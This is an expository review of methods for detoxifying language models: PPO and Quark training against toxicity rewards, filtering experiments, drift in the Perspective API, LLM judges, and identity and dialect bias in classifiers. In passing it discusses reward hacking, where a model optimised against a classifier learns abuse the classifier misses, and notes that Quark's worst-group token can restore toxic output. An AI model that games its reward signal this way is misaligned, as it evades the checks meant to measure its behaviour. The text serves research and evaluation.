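The link to GeDi becomes exact if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the text is non-toxic. Since e^(log p / β) = p^(1/β), the optimum is

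π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × P(non-toxic | y)^(1/β).

This is GeDi's formula with ω = 1/β, applied to whole texts instead of single tokens. The ω of 30 that Krause and colleagues used corresponds to a β of about 0.033. At β = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, which Korbak and colleagues use to interpret the training as inference. The original model is the prior, the classifier provides the evidence, and the ideal model is the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being non-toxic.

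The studies below use the score itself instead of its logarithm, which makes little difference for mild text. Lowering toxicity from 0.10 to 0.01 raises 1 minus toxicity by 0.09 and its logarithm by 0.095. The difference is large for highly toxic text, because the logarithm falls without limit as toxicity approaches 1.

Whole-text and token-by-token weighting can also lead to different texts. Suppose a model continues "My neighbour is" with "full" or "tired", each half the time, and half of the texts with "full" end in an insult. With a perfect classifier, the whole-text optimum removes the insulting texts and keeps the rest in proportion, so two thirds of the remaining texts continue with "tired" and one third with "full". GeDi scores only the text so far, in which "full" is harmless, so it leaves the two words equally likely and steers away from the insult later. Training against finished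 texts can therefore teach a model to avoid harmless openings that often lead to toxic endings. Reward-augmented decoding is in between, since its reward model learned to predict the final label from the beginning of a comment.

In this example, discarding toxic texts and sampling again produces the same distribution as the whole-text optimum. Korbak and colleagues use this correspondence to separate two ways detoxification can fail. The target distribution can be wrong, for instance because the classifier penalises harmless text, or training can fail to reach it. Better optimisation helps only with the second problem.

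Training often falls short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small GPT-2 with a known sentiment reward by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. After training on 2 million continuations, the model earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, although longer training closed most of the gap. The theory also gives little guidance on which β to choose, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

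### PPO on the smallest GPT-2

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, applied this recipe to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They trained their own reward classifier on Civil Comments and designed it to be less biased against identity groups. It gave non-toxic text a positive reward and toxic text a negative one. Their baseline was the reward for the continuation that the model produces when it always picks its most probable token, so they did not need to train the second network that PPO usually requires to predict the reward.

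They started β at 0.1 and let it adjust towards a divergence of 18 nats, which is a loose limit. If the limit applies to a whole continuation of 20 tokens, the trained model can on average give each token it picks about 2.5 times its original probability. Ziegler and colleagues had used targets of 6 and 10 nats for continuations of 24 tokens.

Faal and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts held back from RealToxicityPrompts. Each model wrote 20 continuations per prompt, instead of the usual 25, and Perspective scored them. Each pair of scores in the table gives expected maximum toxicity, then toxicity probability.

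| Method on GPT-2 (124M) | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.642 / 0.700 | 0.357 / 0.234 |
| PPLM | 0.606 / 0.657 | 0.426 / 0.337 |
| DExperts | 0.684 / 0.668 | 0.343 / 0.216 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.487 / 0.454 | 0.287 / 0.139 |
| PPO | 0.174 / 0.040 | 0.118 / 0.005 |

On toxic prompts, the probability that at least one of 20 continuations is toxic falls from 0.70 to 0.04. If all prompts carried the same risk, the share of toxic continuations would fall from about 6% to 0.2%.

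The comparison with the steering methods is less convincing. DExperts barely reduces toxicity here and even raises expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts, although it worked well when Liu and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Large. The setup probably didn't suit it. Unmodified GPT-2 also scores only about half as high on non-toxic prompts as Gehman and colleagues reported. Using 20 continuations instead of 25 explains only a small part of that gap. An update to Perspective, like the one Deng and Raffel had to correct for, may be the reason.

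### Quark: sorting samples by reward

PPO has many settings and is sensitive to noise in the reward, and it usually needs the second network mentioned above. Lu and colleagues designed Quark to avoid these complications by turning reinforcement learning into ordinary next-token training. It repeats three steps:

1. **Exploration.** The model writes a continuation of each training prompt, Perspective scores it, and the software adds it to a growing pool.
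2. **Quantisation.** The software sorts the pool by reward and divides it into five equal groups. Each group has its own special token.
3. **Learning.** The model trains on continuations from all five groups, with the group's token placed before the prompt. A KL penalty keeps its predictions close to the original's.

The model thus learns what each fifth of its output looks like, from least to most toxic. In the next exploration step and after training, the software puts the token for the least toxic group in front of the prompt. The groups are relative, so the standard rises as the pool improves. In the experiments, toxicity fell in all five groups during training.

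The tokens resemble GeDi's codes for toxic and non-toxic text, but they describe the model's own output, and their meaning changes as the model improves. They can also be used to bring back the old behaviour, since the token for the worst group prompts the model to write the most toxic text. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the parameters for such tokens before publishing a model, though they don't claim this makes the model safe.

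Unlike PPO, Quark penalizes the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, rather than the reverse, and computes it exactly over the whole vocabulary at each token. The penalty is therefore large when the trained model gives very little probability to a token that was likely under the original. Because the direction is reversed, the formula for π* doesn't describe Quark exactly.

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with Quark on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested it on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts that Liu and colleagues had used. They also trained a version with PPO, and tested all the methods on prompts for short stories, which they had not used in training with either Quark or PPO.

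| Method on GPT-2 Large | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Toxicity probability, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.610 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 0.363 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 0.050 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 0.156 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

The effect carries over to the story prompts, so the models didn't just learn to handle the benchmark's sentence beginnings. Quark's lead over PPO is small. When people compared the two on RealToxicityPrompts, they found Quark's text less toxic in 12% of cases and PPO's in another 12%.

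There are two reasons to be careful with the lead over DExperts. First, Quark and PPO were trained against Perspective, which also scored the test, whereas the guide models in GeDi and DExperts were trained on human labels. Second, the benchmark scores for the older methods date from 2021, while Lu and colleagues used Perspective between January and May 2022, so an update to Perspective in between may account for part of the improvement. Neither problem affects the comparison between Quark and PPO.

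Lu and colleagues also removed parts of Quark to find out which ones matter, using a separate set of prompts on which the full method had a toxicity probability of 0.035:

- When the original model did all the exploring, the probability was 0.183. Sorting a fixed collection of GPT-2's output is therefore much less effective than sampling again from the improved model.
- Without the special tokens, training only on the best samples gave 0.146.
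- With the tokens but training only on the best group, it fell to 0.014, at a high cost in variety.
- Without the KL penalty, it was 0.031.

The last result is surprising because PPO depends heavily on the penalty. When Faal and colleagues removed it, their model's text broke down into repetition. A likely explanation is that Quark imitates samples from all five groups, including the worst, instead of pushing directly towards the highest reward, which may be enough to keep its output close to ordinary text.

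### Rewards for single sentences

A single score at the end of a text doesn't show where the toxic part is. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave PPO a reward after every sentence instead:

reward for sentence j = toxicity of sentences 1 to j − 1, minus toxicity of sentences 1 to j.

Suppose a text has a toxicity score of 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.70 after the second and 0.60 after the third. The rewards are −0.05, −0.65 and +0.10, so the second sentence gets most of the penalty. The third gets a small positive reward because it dilutes the insult in the second.

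These rewards add up to −0.60, the negative of the full text's toxicity score. A single reward of 1 minus toxicity would be 0.40, and it is always exactly 1 higher than the sum. So, unless training discounts later rewards, both versions favour the same texts and have the same optimum, and the sentence rewards only make it easier to find.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write continuations of up to 48 tokens. They took the highest toxicity score among four continuations per prompt and averaged it over prompts and three training runs. The average was 0.192 for the original model, 0.136 for DExperts, 0.130 for PPO with a single reward and 0.081 for PPO with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards than with a single reward, but sentence rewards require more calls to Perspective, one for each sentence.

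This is a big difference for texts limited to a few sentences. However, PPO with a single reward reduced toxicity by only 32% here, compared with 59% in Lu and colleagues' experiment. The measures differ, since one takes the worst of 4 continuations and the other the worst of 25, but longer or better-tuned training might have narrowed the gap. The evidence that sentence rewards speed up learning is stronger than the evidence that they lead to a better final model.

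### Which studies used the same scorer twice?

Training a model against a classifier nearly always improves the model's score on that classifier. A test with a different scorer is more informative, because the model can't have adapted to that scorer's errors.

| Study | Reward during training | Automatic toxicity test |
|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues | Own classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments | Share of replies with swearwords |
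| Faal and colleagues | Own classifier, trained on Civil Comments | Perspective |
| Lu and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective |
| Wu and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective |

By this standard, Faal and colleagues have the best evidence of the three studies from 2022 and 2023. Their model's toxicity probability fell from 0.70 to 0.04 according to a classifier not used in training. The two classifiers aren't fully independent, though. Jigsaw runs Perspective and also collected the labels for Civil Comments, so both may make some of the same mistakes.

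### Toxicity rewards in 2025 and 2026

The KL-penalised objective is still in general use, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents it as the typical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward is different in RLHF, where people compare texts written by the model and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer.

Ziegler and colleagues found an early reason to prefer human comparisons of a model's text to a ready-made classifier. They trained one model to write cheerful fiction using a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews, and another using 5,000 human comparisons of GPT-2's continuations. Raters preferred the second model's text in 77% of cases. The experiment concerned sentiment, but toxicity classifiers have the same weakness when they are trained on comments by people rather than on model output.

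Separate toxicity scores still serve as rewards for narrower tasks, such as training rewriters, which turn a toxic comment into a polite one with the same meaning. Some of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO needs no second network to predict the reward, because it compares several versions of each text written by the model. Each version's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the advantages are about 1.2, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.2. Rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.93 would give nearly the same advantages, so GRPO can keep training the model on tiny differences in score after all the versions have become harmless. A rewriter also needs a second reward for preserving the meaning, or it could get a perfect score by deleting the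 comment's content.

It is unclear whether any large developer includes a separate toxicity score in the reward for its current models. A general reward model may make one unnecessary, because the people whose comparisons train it will tend to reject insulting answers. Projects that use Perspective as a reward will have to replace it when the service closes at the end of 2026, and nobody will be able to repeat the Quark experiment with its original reward after that.

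## Does a lower toxicity score mean less toxic text?

When detoxification lowers a model's toxicity scores, people usually find its text less toxic on average too. However, the score becomes less informative as it falls, because most of the remaining high scores belong to harmless text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) found both results by detoxifying a model in several ways and asking people to rate what it wrote.

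### DeepMind's experiment

The model had 1.4 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 XL. It was trained on C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents that had been keyword-filtered for insults and slurs. Of these documents, 0.6% scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training text. Welbl and colleagues tried three interventions, separately and together.

Training-data filtering removes every document whose Perspective score exceeds a threshold, and a new model then trains on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of C4. A sensible threshold for comment moderation is between 0.7 and 0.9, so nearly every document the filter removed scored too low for a moderator to act on.

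Output filtering generates up to four continuations and returns the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none passes. Welbl and colleagues trained a separate classifier for this on Civil Comments, so that Perspective would not be used both to filter the text and to evaluate the results. They built the classifier on BERT, an older Google language model that is mostly useful for classifying text. The last intervention was PPLM, the gradient method, which they ran with 15 moves per token.

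The table shows the automatic results on RealToxicityPrompts. The rows with PPLM use 10,000 prompts instead of the full set because PPLM is slow.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
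| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| PPLM | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Output filter | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three (training filter at 0.05) | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Choosing the best of four samples lowered the toxicity score more than discarding 78% of the training data. With all three interventions combined, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 17 times lower than the best figure Gehman and colleagues had reported. Welbl and colleagues then turned to human raters because the benchmark had almost nothing left to measure.

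Welbl and colleagues collected 300 continuations for each setting. A random sample would have contained hardly any with high scores, so they included more of these and weighted the averages to correct for it. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text, using the same four labels as Perspective's own raters. Raters were told to judge only what the continuation added, so if the prompt insulted a group and the model then praised the group's folk songs, the right answer was "not toxic". Welbl and colleagues dropped the "not sure" answers, counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average.

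The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the original model's texts, which is similar to other studies of toxicity. This measure is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The instructions left several cases open, such as neutral reports about war, quotations of insults, sarcasm and rudeness about Nazis. The human ratings are therefore noisy too, but they are more relevant than the classifier's scores because detoxification is meant to spare people toxic text.

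### Two results that seem to conflict

Across the eight settings, the average human toxicity rating generally fell along with the average Perspective score, so the interventions did make the model less toxic.

For the continuations that scored above 0.75, however, Welbl and colleagues found that the average human rating dropped to almost zero as the interventions became stronger, while the average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85 in every setting. After strong detoxification, most of these texts were false positives, and a disproportionate number mentioned identity terms such as "gay".

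This second result rests on small samples. Only about 15% of the 300 texts in each setting came from the highest band of scores, and only three texts remained in that band when all three interventions were combined, so the trend across the settings is more convincing than any single figure.

### Why most of the remaining high scores are wrong

Both results are to be expected if toxic text becomes rare while the classifier stays equally accurate. Suppose the classifier scores 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones above 0.75, and a model writes 10,000 continuations before detoxification and 10,000 after.

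| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 1,000 | 10 |
| Toxic texts scoring above 0.75 | 800 | 8 |
| Harmless texts scoring above 0.75 | 90 | 100 |
| Share of high scores that are correct | 90% | 7% |

The number of high scores falls by 88%, from 890 to 108, while toxicity falls by 99%, so false positives make detoxification look less successful than it was. Further optimisation will mostly teach the model to avoid harmless text, because 100 of the 108 texts that still score high are harmless. Welbl and colleagues similarly say it is unclear whether pushing the score down further would reduce toxicity or only worsen the side effects.

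The way Jigsaw scales the scores adds to the problem. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw's documentation describes scores normalised against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic. If a score s is accurate on such a dataset, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the same text is toxic in a collection where a share b of texts is toxic:

odds = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b).

For a score of 0.85, the first factor is about 5.7. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, the odds that a text with this score is toxic are 0.63, or a probability of 39%. If 1% are toxic, the probability is 5%. So an average score of 0.85 is not very surprising even when human ratings are near zero. The calculation assumes that a model's harmless text resembles the harmless half of Jigsaw's dataset, which may not be true.

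### Using the reward as the judge

False negatives distort the score in the other direction. In the example, 200 of the original 1,000 toxic texts score 0.75 or less. If a filter discarded everything above 0.75, a test with the same classifier would find no toxic texts among the remaining 9,110, although 200 of them would be toxic. The filter would greatly reduce the share of toxic texts, from 10% to 2.2%, but the test would suggest that it had removed them all.

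Reinforcement learning could widen this gap because it rewards any change that lowers the score, including a switch from open insults to abuse that the classifier misses. For example, Perspective tends to miss hate speech that depends on background knowledge.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* describes how widely researchers used Perspective to label datasets, filter language models' training text and evaluate the trained models. If Perspective wrongly filters out a kind of harmless text, the evaluation won't reveal the loss, because Perspective would also score that text as toxic.

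Welbl and colleagues only partly avoided this. Their output filter used a separate classifier, but their training filter used Perspective, which they also used to score the results. They compared both classifiers with the human ratings. The table gives the rank correlations, which are 1 if the classifier ranks the texts in the same order as the raters and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Perspective and raters | BERT classifier and raters |
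|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training filter at 0.05 (uses Perspective) | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter (uses BERT) | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three (training filter at 0.05) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The training filter results fit the theory that a classifier measures toxicity less accurately once it has been used to shape the model, because Perspective's correlation fell a lot and the BERT classifier's only a little. The output filter results don't fit, since that filter used the BERT classifier, yet Perspective's correlation fell and BERT's held up. Adding PPLM to the two filters brought both correlations back to about where they started. With 300 texts per setting and raters who often disagree, I would not expect a clear pattern, and we can't tell from the table how much it matters that the same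 classifier both shapes the model and scores it. None of these models had gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how far a model optimised directly against Perspective would exploit its errors.

### Short fragments and unfamiliar text

The usual RealToxicityPrompts test cuts each continuation off after 20 tokens. That is often too little text to judge whether it is toxic, and the cutoff can split a word. If "assessment" is cut after its first three letters, the continuation ends in a swearword, which may raise the toxicity score.

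Welbl and colleagues repeated the automatic test with continuations of up to 100 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end. On non-toxic prompts, the original model's toxicity probability fell from 0.44 in the short test to 0.37 in the long one, and that of the model with the strictest training filter fell from 0.17 to 0.04. The filter therefore reduced measured toxicity by 61% in the short test and 89% in the long one. Some of the filtered model's apparent toxicity in the short test probably came from cutting text off mid-sentence, but longer texts also differ in other ways. For example, a mild insult counts for less among many polite sentences.

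Model output also differs from the text Perspective was trained on, and Perspective's scores agreed less well with Gehman and colleagues' own ratings on GPT-2's text than on web pages. *HateBench* (2025) compared hate-speech detectors with human labels on text from several newer models. Among texts that the raters judged free of hate speech, Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of those by GPT-3.5, but only 46.3% of those by GPT-4. Some of the texts it flagged may have been rude without being hateful, in which case a high toxicity score was correct.

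### A score that changes

Unlike Deng and Raffel, many researchers copied the scores of older methods from earlier publications, even though Jigsaw often updated Perspective without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) by rescoring old texts with Perspective.

When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of prompts classified as toxic had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000 still did.

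They then rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranks language models. HELM was only about six months old, and its operators had added models at different times. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd least toxic. The most recently added models kept their scores, so the original ranking had favoured newer entries.

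Detoxification research had the same problem. UDDIA, a method from late 2022, was published with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, but the same texts scored 0.236 a few months later. Its developers had compared it with scores that Liu and colleagues published in 2021. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, UDDIA did worse relative to the older methods than first reported. They advise researchers to rescore all available texts at the same time, publish their models' output and state the date of scoring. They also suggest that a benchmark like HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever it adds a model, to detect changes in Perspective.

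Rescoring will be impossible once Perspective closes at the end of 2026. As of October it still works for existing users, but Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool and because its own mission has changed. It offers no help with moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* releases Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not to score a new model's output.

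### What replaces Perspective?

*Bye Bye Perspective API* reviews the main alternatives and finds problems with each:

- Detoxify is a free classifier that anyone can download, so its version can stay fixed. But it learned from Jigsaw's data, covers 7 languages instead of 18 and tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the tone.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it, just as Jigsaw could.
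- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable language models that check text against a written policy. The user can define toxicity to suit the task, but results then depend on the exact wording of the policy.

For new studies, it recommends human labels where possible, or downloadable classifiers with clearly stated versions. Many researchers now ask a general language model to rate the text. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, notes as one reason that Perspective estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. In that study, an OpenAI model's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, and a small Google model's had 0.72.

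The most detailed comparison is Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026). Fifteen people rated the toxicity of each of 521 sentences, written by a language model, from 1 to 7. Ten other models, all recent, then rated the same sentences, using three versions of the instructions and four rating scales. On average, a model's mean rating was 0.16 points away from the human mean. Perspective was 0.82 points below the human mean, and Detoxify was 1.03 points below.

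This comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the classifiers' scores from 0 to 1 onto 1 to 7, which treats a probability as a degree of severity. If one person in ten would call a sentence toxic, a good classifier gives it 0.1, which becomes 1.6. The same people might well give it an average rating of 2.5 because it is slightly rude. The result shows that language models are better at estimating severity, but not necessarily at telling toxic text from harmless text.

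The choice of scale also affected the language models' ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the sentences 0.31 points too high on average, probably because 0 looks like "neutral" when it is meant as the midpoint. Changing only the scale shifted a model's average rating by up to 0.93 points, and no model was best under all conditions. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation by 35%.

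Language-model judges also produce false positives. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested one on 7,838 machine-written texts, and its judgment of whether a text was hateful matched the human label 86.4% of the time. It labeled 748 harmless texts hateful and missed 270 hateful ones. In a smaller test on output from newer models, it again mislabeled about three times as many harmless texts as hateful ones.

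Good overall agreement can hide a systematic bias. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with the crowdworkers' labels for 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, flagged 12% of the harmless comments without "you" or a similar form, but 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but accepted the sentence when "you" was changed to "they". All seven models had this bias to some degree.

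Replies deep in a discussion thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising with depth, while the human labels show a slight fall. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, and Yue and Vance chose a cutoff that marked as many comments toxic as the crowd had, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did. But Haiku's ratings still produced the false rise, and Gemma's didn't.

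Using a judge with this bias as a reward could train a model to stop addressing its reader. Yue and Vance found the bias in discussions on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, but not in conversations between people and chatbots, which are closer to the text that such a reward would score.

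## Why do toxicity classifiers flag harmless text, and what does optimisation do with the error?

Toxicity classifiers flag harmless text mainly because of two problems with their training data. The first is sampling bias, where the data contains so much abuse of a group that the classifier learns to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse, even if every label is correct. The second is annotation bias, where the labels are wrong, for instance because raters misread a dialect they don't speak. The resulting error is often modest, such as a score of 0.4 for a text that deserves 0.05, but a model optimised to lower the score can stop writing such text almost completely.

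### Sampling bias

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

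0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58%.

A direct count agrees with this estimate. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) found 868 comments with the word in the published data, 57.4% of them toxic. The table shows the same calculation for other terms. The figures for rare words are rough because they are based on few comments and rounded percentages.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
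|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

If a classifier could use only the fact that a comment contained "gay", 0.58 would be the right score, at least for arguments on Wikipedia. A neural network can also use the rest of the sentence, but it only learns to do so if the training data has enough harmless sentences with the word. Otherwise the word alone predicts the labels well, and nothing in "I am a gay man" counts strongly against it. The sentence is also short, as toxic comments tend to be. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a classifier rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some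 people are straight".

Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, to one model's training data, so that comments with each identity term were toxic no more often than comments of the same length in general. A control model got 4,620 random passages. They tested the models on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ⟨identity⟩", with 51 terms. They then added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total was 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the model with the targeted passages.

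The targeted passages removed 29% of the disparity, and extra data by itself removed none. This is good evidence that the imbalance causes part of the bias, but it doesn't show that it causes all of it. The rest of the disparity may have remained because the added passages were too different from comments, since encyclopedia articles rarely contain sentences like "I am gay".

### Annotation bias

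The template test works because anyone can see that "I am a gay man" is harmless. Annotation bias is harder to detect because the usual test compares a classifier with labels from the same kind of raters. If those raters misjudge a dialect, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for racial bias in two collections of labelled tweets. Crowdworkers had labelled 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither, and another 99,996 as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African-American English (AAE). This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

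They then trained a classifier on each collection. Of the AAE tweets that the raters had not called offensive, the first classifier labelled 46.3% offensive, compared with 9.0% for White-Aligned English (WAE). The second classifier's corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE and 4.5% for WAE. These figures only count tweets that the classifier judged more harshly than the raters did, so the classifiers added errors of their own. If the raters wrongly called an AAE tweet offensive or abusive and the classifier agreed, that counts as a correct detection.

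The pattern also appeared when Sap and colleagues used Twitter users' self-reported race instead of guessing the dialect. The first classifier gave tweets by Black users an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by White users. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

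The AAE tweets in these collections could have been more offensive, so these results don't prove that the raters were wrong. The smaller collection came from a search for terms listed in a hate-speech database, and that search may have picked up an unrepresentative sample of AAE. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, without testing it, that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect.

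Their second experiment avoids most of this problem by keeping the tweets the same and changing what raters know. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Raters could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the table shows the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

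| What raters knew | Could offend someone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant, except the effect of dialect on whether raters were offended themselves. Since the wording of the tweets was identical, part of the offence must have come from how raters understood them. However, 75% of the raters were White, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. We also can't tell from the experiment how many of the remaining "yes" answers were mistakes.

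Sap and colleagues also report that Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" 0.95 for toxicity and "I saw him yesterday" 0.06. AAE speakers can use the first sentence to mean the second, without any insult.

Raters differ in their attitudes as well as their knowledge. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises later research by Sap and others (2022), in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call AAE toxic. A model trained against such raters' labels could learn to avoid the dialect and still produce some of the abuse aimed at its speakers. Adding raters would make the average label less noisy but wouldn't remove a bias that most of them share.

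### Is there a neutral standard of civility?

Some linguists object to the category of toxicity itself. *NLP as language ideology* (Chronis, 2026) argues that the industry defines toxicity by contrasting civil, healthy, rational speech with unhealthy, emotional speech. The ideal speaker states facts and debates them calmly. Chronis calls this view "referentialist" because it treats conveying information as the main purpose of language. On this account, toxicity detection helps create the norm it is meant to measure, and may reinforce the exclusion of people who don't talk that way.

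Chronis's examples come from a dataset for rewriting toxic text. A rewriter that only has to preserve the factual content can discard humour, emotion, rhythm and signs of belonging to a group. Changing "I saw his ass yesterday" to "I saw him yesterday" keeps the facts, but the sentence no longer sounds like one friend talking to another.

The argument for a common standard starts with the harm that abuse does. A Toda Peace Institute report on AI and public discourse describes toxic speech as harming both its targets and the quality of public debate, and discusses how AI could help protect norms of discussion. Leaving abuse in place can also silence its targets by driving them away. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which consistent rules increased users' trust in moderation. Moderators of a forum for strangers can hardly apply a different standard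 to each speaker, because they often don't know who is speaking or how the people in a conversation know each other.

Both sides have a point, but the case for a common standard is stronger for comment sections than for language models. Jigsaw defines toxicity by whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, which makes sense for a news site. A language model also writes fiction and private messages, where swearing or anger may be appropriate. A common standard also doesn't justify the errors that Sap and colleagues found, because a forum can ban insults without treating a harmless AAE phrase as one.

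### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 using four datasets. The table shows results for two of them, Civil Comments and ToxiGen. ToxiGen is a largely machine-written collection of hate speech that mostly avoids slurs. The last column comes from a manual review of false positives from ToxiGen and another dataset, and shows how many were neutral sentences flagged because of an identity term.

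| Service | Harmless text flagged, Civil Comments | Harmless text flagged, ToxiGen | Hateful text missed, ToxiGen | False positives due to a neutral identity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.2% | 51.9% | 20% |
| Google Cloud | 58.4% | 39.1% | 35.5% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 16.4% | 63.9% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 5.6% | 33.2% | 15% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 6% |

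Perspective flagged the fewest harmless texts in both datasets, and neutral mentions of a group caused few of its false positives. Jigsaw's work on identity terms may have helped. But Civil Comments is a favourable test for Perspective, because Jigsaw collected the labels. On a third dataset, HateXplain, Perspective flagged 42.3% of the harmless texts. It also missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, so its low false positive rate there is partly due to flagging few texts of any kind.

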